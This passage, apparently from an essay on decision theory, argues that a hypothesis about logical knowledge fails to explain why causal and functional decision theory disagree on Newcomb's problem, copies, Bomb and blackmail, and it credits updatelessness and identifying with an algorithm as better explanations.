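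The hypothesis doesn't explain why CDT and FDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, copies, Bomb or blackmail, because each theory gives the same advice in these cases whether or not the agent knows every logical truth. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why Dai and Soares disagree about how to suppose that a program has a different output. Christiano's and Kollin's explanations better explain the disputes between CDT and FDT. Being updateless accounts for FDT's advice in Bomb and blackmail, and identifying with an algorithm accounts for its advice about copies.
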